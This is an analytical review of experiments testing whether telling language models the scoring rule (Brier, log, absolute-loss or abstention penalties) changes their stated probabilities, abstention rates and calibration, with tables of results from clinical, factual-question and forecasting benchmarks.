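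These estimates also depend on how Yamin and colleagues combined the standard deviations of the 200 cases in a task. They describe the figure as "the standard deviation across repetitions", which could be a simple average. If so, the noise floors in the table are too low, because the most variable cases contribute disproportionately to a root-mean-square difference. For example, if half the cases had a standard deviation of zero and the other half 20 points, the average would be 10 points, but the noise floor for five-run averages would be 8.9 points instead of 6.3. If the standard deviations of the actual cases were similarly spread, GPT-5's shift with high reasoning would be within the noise, and the shifts of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning would be only slightly above it.

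Llama's shift is too large for any of these choices to matter. It exceeds even the single-run noise floor on all four tasks. The contrast is greatest on diabetes, where the shift was 25.2 points and the standard deviation was 4.0.

### The improper rule

A model would minimize its expected absolute loss by reporting 0% or 100%. Yamin and colleagues chose the heart-disease cases so that the reference probabilities were spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1. If a model's beliefs were spread in the same way, moving each to the nearer extreme would produce a root-mean-square shift of √(1/12), or about 29 points. Under absolute loss, the shift on this task was 4.4 points for GPT-5 with high reasoning, 8.0 with minimal reasoning and 7.5 for DeepSeek-R1. These models didn't follow the formula literally, though the request for a "best probability estimate" may have discouraged that.

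Llama's 24.2-point shift on the heart-disease task is closer to what a score-seeking model would show, but Llama also shifted 24.0 points under squared error, which gives no reason to move to the extremes. On the remaining tasks, the shifts under the two rules differed by at most about a percentage point. A root-mean-square shift has no direction, so Llama could have moved differently under each rule and ended up equally far from the control. It is more likely that the two prompts had the same effect because they share most of their wording.

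Extra effort probably doesn't explain Llama's shift, because Llama has no hidden reasoning stage and the prompt allowed only two lines of output. Llama may have responded to the announcement of an evaluation, the word "IMPORTANT" or just the added paragraph. Yamin and colleagues didn't test an irrelevant sentence, which would have helped separate these possibilities. The prompt about Bayesian reasoning moved all four sets of answers further than either rule did, by 14 points for both GPT-5 settings, 20 for DeepSeek-R1 and 27 for Llama.

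### Whether the answers improved

A large shift in an answer can leave its accuracy unchanged. If the right probability is 60% and the answer moves from 80% to 40%, it is off by 20 points both before and after. Yamin and colleagues could check whether accuracy improved because they had a reference probability for every case. They estimated it from patients or survey respondents with similar characteristics for heart disease and diabetes, and took it from the expert's models for fever and crying. The table gives the root-mean-square error of the answers against these references, in percentage points and averaged over the tasks.

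| Model | Control | Squared error stated | Absolute loss stated | Bayesian reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 22.4 | 24.2 | 24.4 | 23.7 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 22.7 | 21.4 | 21.6 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21.9 | 22.2 | 21.8 | 27.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 34.3 | 33.9 | 34.1 | 27.8 |

The expected Brier score exceeds the best achievable score by the square of this error, so squaring the average errors in the table gives an estimate of how stating the rule would change the score. The changes are about +0.008 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, −0.006 for GPT-5 with high reasoning, +0.002 for DeepSeek-R1 and −0.003 for Llama. Lower scores are better, so the score improves slightly in two cases and worsens slightly in the other two, and the average change is close to zero.

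Llama had the most room for improvement. If the references in every task had been spread as evenly as those for heart disease, answering 50% every time would have given an error of 29 points, less than Llama's 34. Llama's answers shifted a lot under the stated rule, but its error barely changed, so worse answers on some cases must have offset better answers on others.

The opposite results for GPT-5's two settings may be more than noise. The change in squared error on a case equals the movement of the answer multiplied by the sum of the old and new errors. With movements of about 11 points and errors of about 23, the change is typically about 0.11 × 0.46 = 0.05. If the 800 cases were independent, the standard error of the average change would be about 0.05/√800, or 0.002, and the changes of +0.008 and −0.006 are several times that. But the cases within a task aren't independent. A prompt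 that makes a model more doubtful about colic in general will affect its answers for all 200 crying infants, and four tasks are too few to predict the effect on a fifth.

Even if the improvement for GPT-5 with high reasoning is real, it can't have depended on the rule being proper, because absolute loss reduced the error almost as much. With minimal reasoning, the error rose by nearly the same amount under both rules. More effort could explain why a reasoning model would improve under either rule, but DeepSeek-R1 also reasons before answering and didn't clearly improve.

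Averaging repeated answers would reduce the Brier score more dependably than stating the rule. A standard deviation of 8.9 points adds about 0.008 to the expected score of a single answer, and averaging five independent answers removes four fifths of that. Averaging would therefore lower the score of GPT-5 with high reasoning by about 0.006 without any change to the prompt, as much as stating the rule appeared to lower it. The other three scores would fall by 0.006 to 0.010.

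Telling the models to reason in a Bayesian way had much larger effects. It raised the error by about 5 points for GPT-5 with high reasoning and for DeepSeek-R1, and lowered it by more than 6 for Llama. Yamin and colleagues overlook Llama's improvement when they conclude from the averages that this prompt was the least accurate. The instruction to begin with the general population may have made the stronger models less accurate on heart disease, because the cases came from hospital patients and were chosen to include equal numbers of high and low risks.

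This choice of cases limits what the errors show about any of the prompts. The descriptions don't identify the hospital whose patients the reference probabilities describe, so part of each model's error may come from not knowing that population, which no scoring rule could correct. In the fever and crying tasks, the model could also be right when it disagrees with the expert. The errors also don't separate calibration from discrimination, and doing so would require the individual answers.

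### Whether the number behaves like a belief

A scoring rule can elicit a model's true belief only if the model has one. Yamin and colleagues' dependence test checks whether the written probability could be the model's belief by comparing it with the model's diagnosis. They also let the model defer instead of making a diagnosis.

If the number were the model's belief, patients given the same probability would be equally likely to have the condition whether or not the model diagnosed them with it. Suppose a model writes 60% for 100 patients and diagnoses half of them with the condition. If 80% of the diagnosed half have it and 40% of the rest do, the 60% is perfectly calibrated, but the model's diagnoses distinguish higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones when its probabilities don't. Predicting from both the diagnosis and the probability would cut the mean squared error from 0.24 to 0.20,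 or by 17%.

Yamin and colleagues prove that this condition holds for any agent that tends to choose actions with higher expected value, even if its choices are partly random. The proof doesn't require knowing which outcomes the agent prefers. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the test. The improvements in prediction were small for the stronger models, but they are minimum estimates of the missing information, because a choice between yes, no and deferring can reveal only part of what a model has inferred.

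The proof assumes that the value of a diagnosis depends only on the diagnosis and the patient's true condition. An honest model could fail the test if it underestimated how much age raises the risk of heart disease and also, for a separate reason, preferred to diagnose older patients. Yamin and colleagues reply that an observer can't distinguish such a preference from a belief, so they count any part of the decision that predicts the condition as belief.

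In the first version, they also tried to account for this possibility by adding the patient's characteristics to a statistical model of the diagnosis. Adding the patient's true condition still improved the statistical model's predictions in 12 of the 16 combinations. This is weak evidence of a hidden belief. The language model saw only the description, so the true condition couldn't improve a statistical model that already captured everything in the description that affects the diagnosis. The improvement more likely means that the statistical model was incomplete.

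The written probabilities did have a clear connection to the decisions. As the probability rose, the models became more likely to choose "Yes" over "No", with no statistically significant reversals in 15 of the 16 combinations. The exception was Llama on diabetes, where half of the comparisons between groups of patients showed a reversal. Stating the rule also produced its largest shift there. One case can't establish a pattern, but stating a scoring rule may shift probabilities more easily when they have little connection to the model's decisions.

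Better calibration wouldn't make the number reflect more of what the model has inferred. If a model wrote 70% wherever it now writes 90%, its calibration might improve, but the same patients would still share the same number and the diagnosis would add just as much information. Yamin and colleagues tested this by statistically recalibrating the probabilities, and the dependence remained in all 16 combinations. It increased in 15, probably because their method can merge different probabilities into one. A stated rule that made a model uniformly less confident would have the same limitation.

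The models' probabilities were also inconsistent with one another. Suppose a model reports that 40% of patients like this one have a certain abnormality, and that the risk of disease is 50% with it and 20% without it. The overall risk should be 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 20% = 32%. If the model reports 45% when asked for the overall risk directly, it isn't clear which number a proper rule should elicit as the model's belief. These inconsistencies were typically much larger for the language models than for a statistical model trained on the reference probabilities.

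Removing the inconsistencies wouldn't be enough either. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argue that coherence alone is too weak to identify a belief. A set of numbers can obey the laws of probability without influencing what the model does. Yamin and colleagues therefore focus their tests on how the model uses the probability in decisions. They found that models whose probabilities matched their decisions better were not reliably more coherent.

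The belief-and-decision tests used the control prompt, so it isn't known whether stating a rule brings the reported probability closer to whatever determines the decisions. Repeating the dependence test with the probabilities from the squared-error prompt would answer this. If the rule drew out information missing from the answers to the control prompt, the diagnosis would add less to the written probability. The diagnosis would also add less if the rule only made the answers less random, so the comparison should use averages of repeated answers under both prompts.

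## Stated penalties, confidence and abstention

For factual questions, the relevant probability is the chance that the model's own answer is right. Researchers who state a scoring rule for such questions usually choose a penalty rule, which gives points for a right answer, subtracts points for a wrong one and gives a fixed credit for abstaining, for instance by replying "I don't know". A penalty rule scores only the decision to answer, whereas the clinical prompts described how an evaluator would score a written probability. Two experiments found that models abstain more when told such a rule, but that the size of the penalty often has little effect. In one of them, the model's written confidence also became better calibrated, probably in part because the model abstained more often.

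### The threshold in a penalty rule

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and abstaining earns nothing. A model with probability p of being right expects p − (1 − p)L points from answering. This is more than zero when

p > L / (1 + L)

A penalty of 1 therefore gives a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 gives 75% and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. The rule can also reward abstaining instead of penalizing errors. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns nothing and abstaining earns t, then answering is better when p exceeds t. The two versions are equivalent when L = t/(1 − t). More generally, if a right answer earns a, a wrong one loses b and abstaining earns g, the model should answer when p exceeds (b + g)/(a + b).

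The decision to answer shows only which side of the threshold the model's belief is on. Under a penalty of 3, a model that is 76% sure and one that is 99% sure should both answer. If the prompt also asks for a written confidence, that number doesn't affect the score, so a model trying to maximize its score has no reason to change it when the penalty changes. Any change must have some other cause. For example, the penalty may make the model more careful, or the decision to abstain may affect the number it writes afterwards.

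### From thresholds to proper scoring rules

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, notes that proper scoring rules are mixtures of threshold decisions like these, a result Mark Schervish published in 1989. Suppose someone uses a reported probability q to decide whether to answer at every threshold t between 0 and 1, answering whenever q is above t. At each threshold, a wrong answer loses t, abstaining loses 1 − t if the answer would have been right, and the other two outcomes lose nothing. These losses favour answering when the belief is above t, as the penalty rule does.

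Adding up the costs over all thresholds, with a weight w(t) on each, gives

total cost if the answer is right = ∫ from q to 1 of (1 − t) w(t) dt

total cost if the answer is wrong = ∫ from 0 to q of t w(t) dt

With a weight of 2 on every threshold, the totals are (1 − q)² and q², which is the Brier score. With a weight of 1/(t(1 − t)), they are −log q and −log(1 − q), which is the log score. The log score's weight is 4 at a threshold of 50% and about 101 at 99%, which is why it penalizes errors near certainty so heavily.

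Misreporting a probability raises the expected penalty only at thresholds between the belief and the report. A model that believes its answer is 70% likely to be correct but reports 90% still correctly answers at a threshold of 60% and abstains at 95%. At a threshold of 80%, it answers when it should abstain, which raises its expected penalty by 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1. Integrating these increases over thresholds from 70% to 90%, with a weight of 2, gives 0.2² = 0.04, which is the difference between the expected Brier scores of 0.25 for reporting 90% and 0.21 for reporting 70%.

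An experimenter would have to repeat a question with many different penalties to learn as much from abstentions as from one honest probability. But penalty rules have an advantage for testing incentives, because the experimenter can change the best action by changing only one number in the prompt. If abstention then rises steadily with the threshold, ordinary sensitivity to wording is an unlikely explanation.

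### Confidence targets in evaluation prompts

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that most benchmarks encourage guessing because a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero. They propose adding a confidence target to the instructions of existing benchmarks. The prompt would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. Some human exams, such as India's engineering entrance exam and formerly the American SAT, state similar penalties.

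They suggest targets of 50%, 75% and 90%, and give penalties of 1, 2 and 9. The penalty for the 75% target should be 3, since 0.75/0.25 = 3. A penalty of 2 would make it worth answering at any confidence above 67%. The later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives the correct figure.

Their sentence states both the threshold and the points, so a model could comply by following the instruction, without working out the threshold or trying to maximize its score. An evaluator can check compliance by comparing accuracy and error rates at several thresholds, so the model doesn't have to report a probability.

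### Effects on the rate of abstention

In their later version, Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 short factual questions. The prompts either told the model never to abstain or offered 50%, 75% or 90% of a right answer's credit for abstaining. All four models abstained more as the credit for abstaining rose. But at 75% and 90%, each scored less than it would have by abstaining every time. A model with calibrated beliefs that applied the threshold correctly would, on average, score at least as much as one that always abstained, so these models were overconfident, misapplied the threshold or both.

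Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found almost no response to stated penalties. They gave ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3-Flash, questions from three benchmarks ranging from school mathematics to Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a very difficult academic test. A right answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned nothing, and the penalty for a wrong answer ranged up to 100. At the highest penalty, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure, but the models still answered almost every HLE question and got most of them wrong. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made a negligible difference.

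Moon separated the effect of the threshold from the effect of offering abstention as a reply. The main tests used 12 checkpoints (versions of a model saved after different stages of training) from four families of open models with three to eight billion parameters. The prompts used Kalai and colleagues' abstention-credit wording, either alone or followed by a line telling the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain". The table gives the percentage of 500 factual questions on which the models abstained, and includes Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model that Moon tested separately.

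| Stated threshold | 12 checkpoints, rule alone | 12 checkpoints, "I abstain" line added | Phi-4, rule alone | Phi-4, "I abstain" line added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 54% | 6% | 18% |
| 50% | 24% | 93% | 17% | 38% |
| 75% | 20% | 91% | 16% | 40% |
| 90% | 19% | 92% | 14% | 41% |

Stating a rule increased abstention, but raising the threshold from 50% to 90% did not increase it further. Without the "I abstain" line, the checkpoints abstained 5.5 percentage points less at the higher threshold. With the line, they abstained so often that the rate had little room to rise. Phi-4's rate had plenty of room but rose by only 2.6 points.

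Other wordings had much larger effects. At a threshold of 75%, the checkpoints abstained on 24% of questions when the prompt stated a penalty of 3 points, and on 10% when it told them to answer only if they were more than 75% sure. They abstained on 35% when a paraphrase offered 0.75 points for "I don't know", and on 55% when the prompt gave no threshold or points and told them to say "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. The rule may have affected the models mainly by giving them permission to abstain.

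Moon also looked for decisions that no fixed belief could explain. If a model declines a question at a threshold of 50%, its belief is below 50%, so it should also decline at 75%. Across five thresholds from 50% to 99%, the checkpoints broke this pattern on 13.5% of questions on average, and one checkpoint broke it on 40%. The stated threshold might have changed a model's belief, or small changes in the prompt might have altered the decision at random.

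Moon found less response to the threshold than Kalai and colleagues did with the same wording, possibly because of the size and ability of the models. However, some of the models that Wang and colleagues tested were much more capable than Moon's and also hardly responded. Rewarding abstention might work better than penalizing errors, though Kalai and colleagues got similar results from both in a small comparison.

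In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the two kinds of payoff separately. They tested a model on PopQA, a set of about 14,000 factual questions, many about obscure subjects. They call the model GPT-5 mini, but their appendix lists the identifier of GPT-5.5. The table compares the threshold under four sets of payoffs with the share of questions the model answered, calculated from the paper's error rates.

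| Right answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" | Threshold for answering | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 70% | 69% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 1.4% | 75% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 99.4% | 69% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | None; always abstain | 43% |

Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 made almost no difference. Raising the credit for "I don't know" to 40 points, 40 times the credit for a right answer, had a large effect, but the model still answered 43% of the questions. The prompt also included an instruction to say "I don't know" if the model "truly" didn't know, which may have confounded the results because that condition differs from the one set by the points.

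### Effects on the stated confidence

Wang and colleagues found that the models' written confidence stayed flat as the penalty rose. An honest model should behave this way, because the penalty affects whether answering is worthwhile, not whether the answer is right. A model that lowered its confidence to justify abstaining would be misreporting its belief. Wang and colleagues, however, describe the flat confidence as a failure to take the penalty into account.

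The flat line also shows only that the size of the penalty had no effect. Measuring the effect of stating the rule at all requires a control prompt without it. Zong and colleagues included one in their test of I-CALM, a prompt that combines payoffs, a request for a confidence between 0 and 1, and five principles such as "Always tell the truth". A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 and "I don't know" earned 0.4. If the model said "I don't know", it still had to give its best guess and its confidence in that guess, so every question had a confidence to score. The table shows the results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA with and without the payoffs. Both versions of the prompt kept the principles and the request for confidence.

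| Measure | With payoffs | Without payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 56% | 76% |
| Errors among those answers | 36% | 43% |
| ECE, all questions | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Brier score, all questions | 0.19 | 0.24 |

The Brier score improved by about 0.05, far more than any benefit from the stated rules in the forecasting or clinical experiments. There were too many questions for chance in their selection to explain the improvement. But the rule gave no points for accurate confidence, so the incentive it stated can't directly explain the improvement either.

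A likely reason for the improvement is that the rule led the model to say "I don't know" on another 20% of the questions and then report lower confidence in its guesses. With the full I-CALM prompt, its confidence in guesses after "I don't know" was mostly between 10% and 40%, with a peak near 30%, and most of those guesses were wrong. If 30% of the guesses on the extra questions were right, and the model reported 30% confidence in them instead of 70%, the average Brier score would fall by 0.2 × 0.4² = 0.032, more than half of the improvement.

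The same explanation fits Wang and colleagues' results, because their models did not abstain more or change their confidence as the penalty rose. An experimenter could test this explanation by stating the payoffs but asking for an answer and a confidence before offering the choice to abstain. If the confidence still improved, the rule would have affected confidence directly.

The payoffs may also matter less for other models. When Zong and colleagues built up the prompt in steps for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and an older 8-billion-parameter Llama model, adding the principles, which mention neither points nor probabilities, improved ECE the most. Removing the principles barely changed GPT-5 mini's calibration.

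Even with its improved calibration, GPT-5 mini did not earn many points. It answered 56.4% of the questions and got 35.5% of those answers wrong, so it earned an average of

0.564 × (0.645 − 0.355) + 0.436 × 0.4 = 0.34

points per question. Applying the same points to its answers without the payoffs gives about 0.20, so stating them did help. But saying "I don't know" to every question would have earned 0.40.

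The remaining tests can't show whether a rule changes the written confidence. Kalai and colleagues based their comparisons on right answers, errors and abstentions. In the main tests, Moon asked for confidence only after a prompt that told the model never to abstain. Moon also gave one model a prompt that stated the threshold rule and asked for a probability before the decision, but judged that prompt by the points earned, not by the accuracy of the probability.

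### Whether decisions match the confidence

A model that abstains equally often at every penalty could still be choosing sensibly which questions to decline. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found that some models do choose sensibly. They gave 1,000 four-option multiple-choice questions to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B and models from DeepSeek and Qwen. Before mentioning abstention, they measured confidence by the likelihood of the chosen option and by a rating the model gave in words. They then repeated the questions with abstention as a fifth option and advised the model that "it's better to be safe than sorry".

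The models were more likely to abstain on questions where their earlier confidence had been low. Confidence had about ten times as much effect as the other factors tested, such as how easily relevant information could be retrieved. The rating in words helped predict abstention even after controlling for the likelihood, although it was worse than the likelihood at separating right answers from wrong ones.

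To test whether confidence causes the decision to abstain, Kumaran and colleagues calculated the average difference between Gemma's activations on high-confidence and low-confidence questions. While Gemma processed new questions, they added that difference to its activations to raise its confidence, or subtracted it to lower its confidence. Gemma abstained less when they added the difference and more when they subtracted it. They left Llama 3.1 70B out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions, so the results describe models that already abstain more often.

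In a final stage, the models were told to choose an answer, rate their confidence and abstain if their confidence was below a stated threshold. The prompt offered no points, so this tests whether models follow an instruction. According to Moon, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions even when the threshold was 10%. A model that believed one of the four options was right would have to give the most likely option a probability of at least 25%, so if it followed the instruction, it would never have abstained at that threshold.

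Wang and colleagues measured how often a model's decision was the best one given its own written confidence. On HLE, averaged over penalties of 10 or more, the models' shares ranged from 12% to 62%. The measure can favor overconfident models. The reasoning version of Qwen3-Next wrote an average confidence of 94%, which would justify answering at a penalty of 10, and its share was 49%. GPT-5-nano's average confidence was 51%, much closer to its accuracy, but its confidence was almost never high enough to justify answering, and its share was only 19%.

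Wang and colleagues also applied the threshold themselves, counting the model as abstaining whenever its written confidence was below it. GPT-5-nano's average points, rescaled to make different penalties comparable, rose from −0.69 to almost zero, and Qwen3-Next's rose from −0.79 to −0.37. The written confidence therefore contained information that the models hadn't used in their decisions. This procedure would not lose points on average if confidence were calibrated, so Qwen3-Next's remaining loss comes from its overconfidence.

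In Moon's tests, the checkpoints answered on average only 6.2 percentage points more often when their written confidence was above the threshold than when it was below. A checkpoint that followed its written confidence would have answered every question when that confidence was above the threshold and none when it was below. The comparison is rough because most checkpoints wrote 90% or more for nearly every answer, leaving few cases below some thresholds.

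Moon therefore also gave the models the probability that their answer was right. The prompt showed the model its own earlier answer, this probability and the rule. At a stated probability of 70%, for example, the model should answer if the threshold is 50% and abstain if it is 90%. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.04 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following it exactly). Some gave considerable weight to their own assessment of the answer instead of the stated probability. When the prompt described only an unspecified quiz question, the average rose to 0.18.

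The larger Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 with its own answers in the prompt. But when it had to judge its own chance of being right, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased its abstentions by only 3.4 points. A model may therefore be able to compare a given probability with a threshold but fail to do so with its own confidence.

The results of Kumaran and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues are compatible, because a model's confidence can determine which questions it declines first while its overall tendency to answer determines how many it declines. A stated penalty would then have to change that tendency to affect the number of questions declined, and penalties usually change it very little.

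### Stating a Brier or log score for the confidence

No model in these experiments was told that its confidence in its own answer would be assessed with a Brier or log score, so the experiments don't show whether stating such a rule would improve that confidence.

The weak response to penalties is only indirect evidence of how models respond to a stated Brier rule. The Brier score is a mixture of thresholds, but a model can score well by reporting its confidence, without considering any of them. Under a penalty rule, it must also compare that confidence with a threshold and overcome any tendency to answer anyway, and Moon's results suggest that many models do poorly at the comparison. A model could fail at this and still respond well to a Brier rule, but a model that is unaffected by a penalty of 100 points may well be unaffected by a sentence about squared error.

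An experimenter could test this by adding one sentence to Moon's request for confidence. The original request, used as the control, comes after the model has answered. It asks how likely the answer is to be right and allows only a number from 0 to 100. The added sentence would state that the evaluator will score this probability with the Brier rule. Because the answer is already fixed, the model couldn't game the rule by deliberately giving a wrong answer.

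These models are so overconfident that they could score much better by reporting lower confidence. When Moon told them never to abstain, the 12 checkpoints were right on 35% to 61% of the questions, but nine of them reported at least 90% confidence on at least 84% of their answers. If a model reported 95% for every answer and half were right, switching to 50% would improve its Brier score from 0.45 to 0.25 and its log score from 1.52 to 0.69. A stated rule could produce that improvement as an incentive only if the model was misreporting its belief.

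## Forecasting benchmarks and systems that state their rule

At least one forecasting benchmark includes a prompt telling models that their confidence in their answers will be scored with a Brier-type rule. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* introduces OpenForesight, a set of questions that language models wrote from news articles, such as who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. The prompt contains the scoring formula and instructions to give a short answer, state the probability that it is right, and maximise the score. The paper reports no test without the stated rule, so its results can't show whether stating it helps. Other well-known benchmarks also use proper scoring rules, but it is unconfirmed whether their prompts state them.

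### Which prompts state the rule

A benchmark's scoring rule is easy to find because the results depend on it, but only the full prompt shows whether the model was told the rule. In the table, "unconfirmed" means that the instructions may or may not include the rule. One row covers *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025), which tested 12 models on 464 Metaculus questions.

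| Benchmark or system | Rule applied | Does the prompt state it? | Form of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench | Brier score | Unconfirmed | Probability of an event |
| Prophet Arena | Brier score, with calibration and betting returns alongside | Unconfirmed | Probability for each proposition, with a short rationale |
| Forecast-Dojo | Brier score summed over outcomes, with accuracy and ECE alongside | Unconfirmed | Probabilities for all the outcomes |
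| Lu's test | Brier score | Unconfirmed | A range, then a probability |
| Metaculus's bot template | Scores based on the log score | Unconfirmed | Probability, on yes-or-no questions |
| OpenForesight | Brier-type score for a single guess | Yes, with an order to maximise it | Short answer and its probability |

Yang and colleagues built the Prophet Arena benchmark on prediction-market events. For each event, every model receives the same news sources, market prices and trading volumes. These inputs don't include a scoring rule, but the instructions given with them could.

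In *Forecast-Dojo*, the agent gets a question and a date, and can search for news, read articles and run code. The environment hides the outcome and the score while the agent is forecasting, but it could still tell the agent at the start which scoring rule will be used, such as the Brier score.

Lu told each model that it was a superforecaster and asked it to consider what might move the forecast up or down. Calling the model a superforecaster may suggest that someone will score the answer, even if the prompt gives no scoring formula.

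Whether models on ForecastBench are told the scoring rule may vary by entry, since each entry could use different instructions. The benchmark's first results covered several ways of running the models, some with retrieved news or a human crowd's forecasts, and its leaderboard has since included an ensemble from an outside company, CassiAI.

For Metaculus, the closest evidence is the standard prompt in Wilson's automated search. That prompt doesn't mention scoring, but the bot template may use different wording. Human forecasters on the site can read the rule in Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, which tells them to predict their true beliefs if they want the best score.

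### The score in the OpenForesight prompt

The prompt scores a right answer as −(1 − p)² and a wrong one as −1 − p², where p is the probability the model assigns to its answer and higher scores are better. Its worked example uses p = 0.5, which gives −0.25 for a right answer and −1.25 for a wrong one.

The formula for wrong answers in the example prompts agrees with these figures. In the general template, however, the brackets appear to square all of −1 − p, which would give +2.25 at p = 0.5 instead of −1.25. A model that followed that version literally would score highest by giving a wrong answer with full confidence. The worked figures and the stated range of −2 to 0 show that only p should be squared.

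The extra −1 for a wrong answer comes from the version of the Brier score that sums over all possible outcomes. The model names only one answer, so the researchers treat its probability for every other answer as zero. If the named answer is wrong, the model loses p² for the probability it gave that answer, plus (0 − 1)² = 1 for the zero probability on the true answer. If the named answer is right, it loses (1 − p)².

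Both cases fit into one formula. Let a be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The score is then

a − 1 − (p − a)²

which is correctness, minus 1, minus the ordinary Brier score. If the answer has a chance c of being right, the average of a is c and the expected Brier score is c(1 − c) + (p − c)². The expected score is therefore

c − 1 − c(1 − c) − (p − c)² = −(1 − c²) − (p − c)²

The last term is zero when p = c and negative otherwise, so the model does best by reporting the probability it believes. Its expected score is then −(1 − c²), which rises with c, so it should also name the answer it thinks most likely.

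Suppose a model gives one candidate a 40% chance of becoming prime minister and another 20%. Naming the first and reporting 40% scores −0.84 on average, compared with −0.96 for naming the second and reporting 20%. Under the Brier score alone, the model would do better by naming the second candidate, with an expected penalty of 0.16 rather than 0.24. Adding correctness to the score removes this incentive to name the less likely candidate, as it does in Damani and colleagues' training reward.

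In this example, choosing the better candidate gains 0.12, as much as correcting a 35-percentage-point error in the reported probability. The choice of answer matters much less on harder questions. Replacing a guess that has no chance of being right with one that has a 10% chance gains only 0.01.

The researchers report results on a different scale from the one in the prompt. They add 1 to every score, so reporting 0% always earns zero, and any higher report earns more than zero if the answer is right and less if it is wrong. This doesn't change the best answer. They call the shifted score a Brier score, but they use the same name for the usual negated score on yes-or-no questions, which runs from −1 to 0. Reporting 50% every time earns −0.25 on the yes-or-no scale, but averages +0.25 on the shifted scale if half the answers are right.

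### No comparison without the rule

The OpenForesight prompt states its rule far more forcefully than the single sentence that Schoenegger and colleagues added to their control prompt. It includes the formula, a worked example, the range of possible scores and a promised reward. It also explains in words that a higher probability earns more if the answer is right and loses more if it is wrong. The instruction to maximise the score makes clear that higher scores are better.

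The explanation in words would also be true of absolute loss, which rewards a model for claiming certainty, so only the formula shows that the rule is proper. A model that used the explanation but not the formula would have the information that its probability affected its score, but not that reporting its actual belief would give the best expected score.

The experiments on OpenForesight vary the training reward, the training questions, the number of retrieved news passages and whether supervised fine-tuning comes first. None of these comparisons removes the rule from the prompt, so the published scores do not show whether stating it made the models better or worse calibrated.

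In one example, Qwen3-8B mentioned the rule in its reasoning. The question was which Australian state besides New South Wales a second surge of rain and wind would affect. Before its forecasting training, the model correctly answered Victoria with a probability of about 85%, and the printed summary of its reasoning didn't mention scoring. Partway through training, it gave the same answer but reported 60%. It wrote that higher probabilities were better for right answers and lower ones for wrong answers, and that it needed to be honest about its confidence.

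The model had repeated the explanation in words without calculating anything. Training on a Brier-based reward may have taught it to pay attention to the rule. The researchers picked the example because it was interesting, so it doesn't show how often the rule affects an answer. The written reasoning also may not explain the lower number. Later in training, the model reported 60% again, this time for Queensland, which was the wrong answer.

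A direct test would run the same questions with and without the passage about scoring. The experimenter would have to compare the answers as well as the probabilities, because the model could name a different person or place once it had read the rule. The test set has 302 questions. If the difference between a question's two scores had a standard deviation of 0.1, the value assumed earlier for Brier scores, the benchmark would have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of

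2.80 × 0.1 / √302 ≈ 0.016

Even with the 1,367 events that Yang and colleagues scored, this would fall only to about 0.008. Those events contain more than 72,000 propositions, but propositions about the same event are too closely related to count as independent.

### Comparing scores from different prompts

Whether a benchmark states its scoring rule matters only if stating it changes the probabilities a model reports. In that case, a benchmark that omits the rule measures the probabilities the model gives by default, while one that states it measures the probabilities the model gives when told how it will be scored.

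Stating the rule could even change which model ranks first. Suppose one model has a Brier score of 0.150 under either prompt, and another scores 0.155 without the rule and 0.145 with it. The second model would rank ahead of the first only on a benchmark that states the rule. Giving every model the same prompt makes the comparison fair in one sense, but the ranking would still apply only to that prompt.

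Small effects matter because the leading scores are close together. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* gives a Brier score of 0.086 for the superforecasters at the top of ForecastBench's leaderboard and 0.103 for the best language-model entries, a gap of 0.017. Schoenegger and colleagues found no detectable effect from a sentence about the Brier score, but their interval included a change of about 0.01, more than half of that gap.

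Benchmarks that compare models with people have a reason to state the scoring rule. Forecasters on Metaculus can look up how the site scores them and what the best strategy is. A model whose prompt omits the rule isn't given this information, which could explain part of its disadvantage. But someone who asks a chatbot about the chance of a strike next week will rarely mention a scoring rule, so a prompt without one is closer to that use. A benchmark could report results with and without the rule.

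Other features of the prompt can have a much larger effect. Lu also asked models to write a script in which the forecasters Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock discuss the event on the day its outcome is known. With the same news articles as in the direct prompt, o3's Brier score worsened from 0.135 to 0.199, and it fell from first place to fifth, behind GPT-4.1 (0.184). One model, Qwen3-235B, did slightly better with the script (0.187 against 0.192).

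The standard error of o3's score was about twice as large with the script, which suggests that Lu used fewer questions for it or that the forecasts were more erratic. If the two scores are treated as independent, the drop is still nearly three standard errors. It is also several times larger than any effect of the Brier sentence that the forecasting experiment could not rule out.

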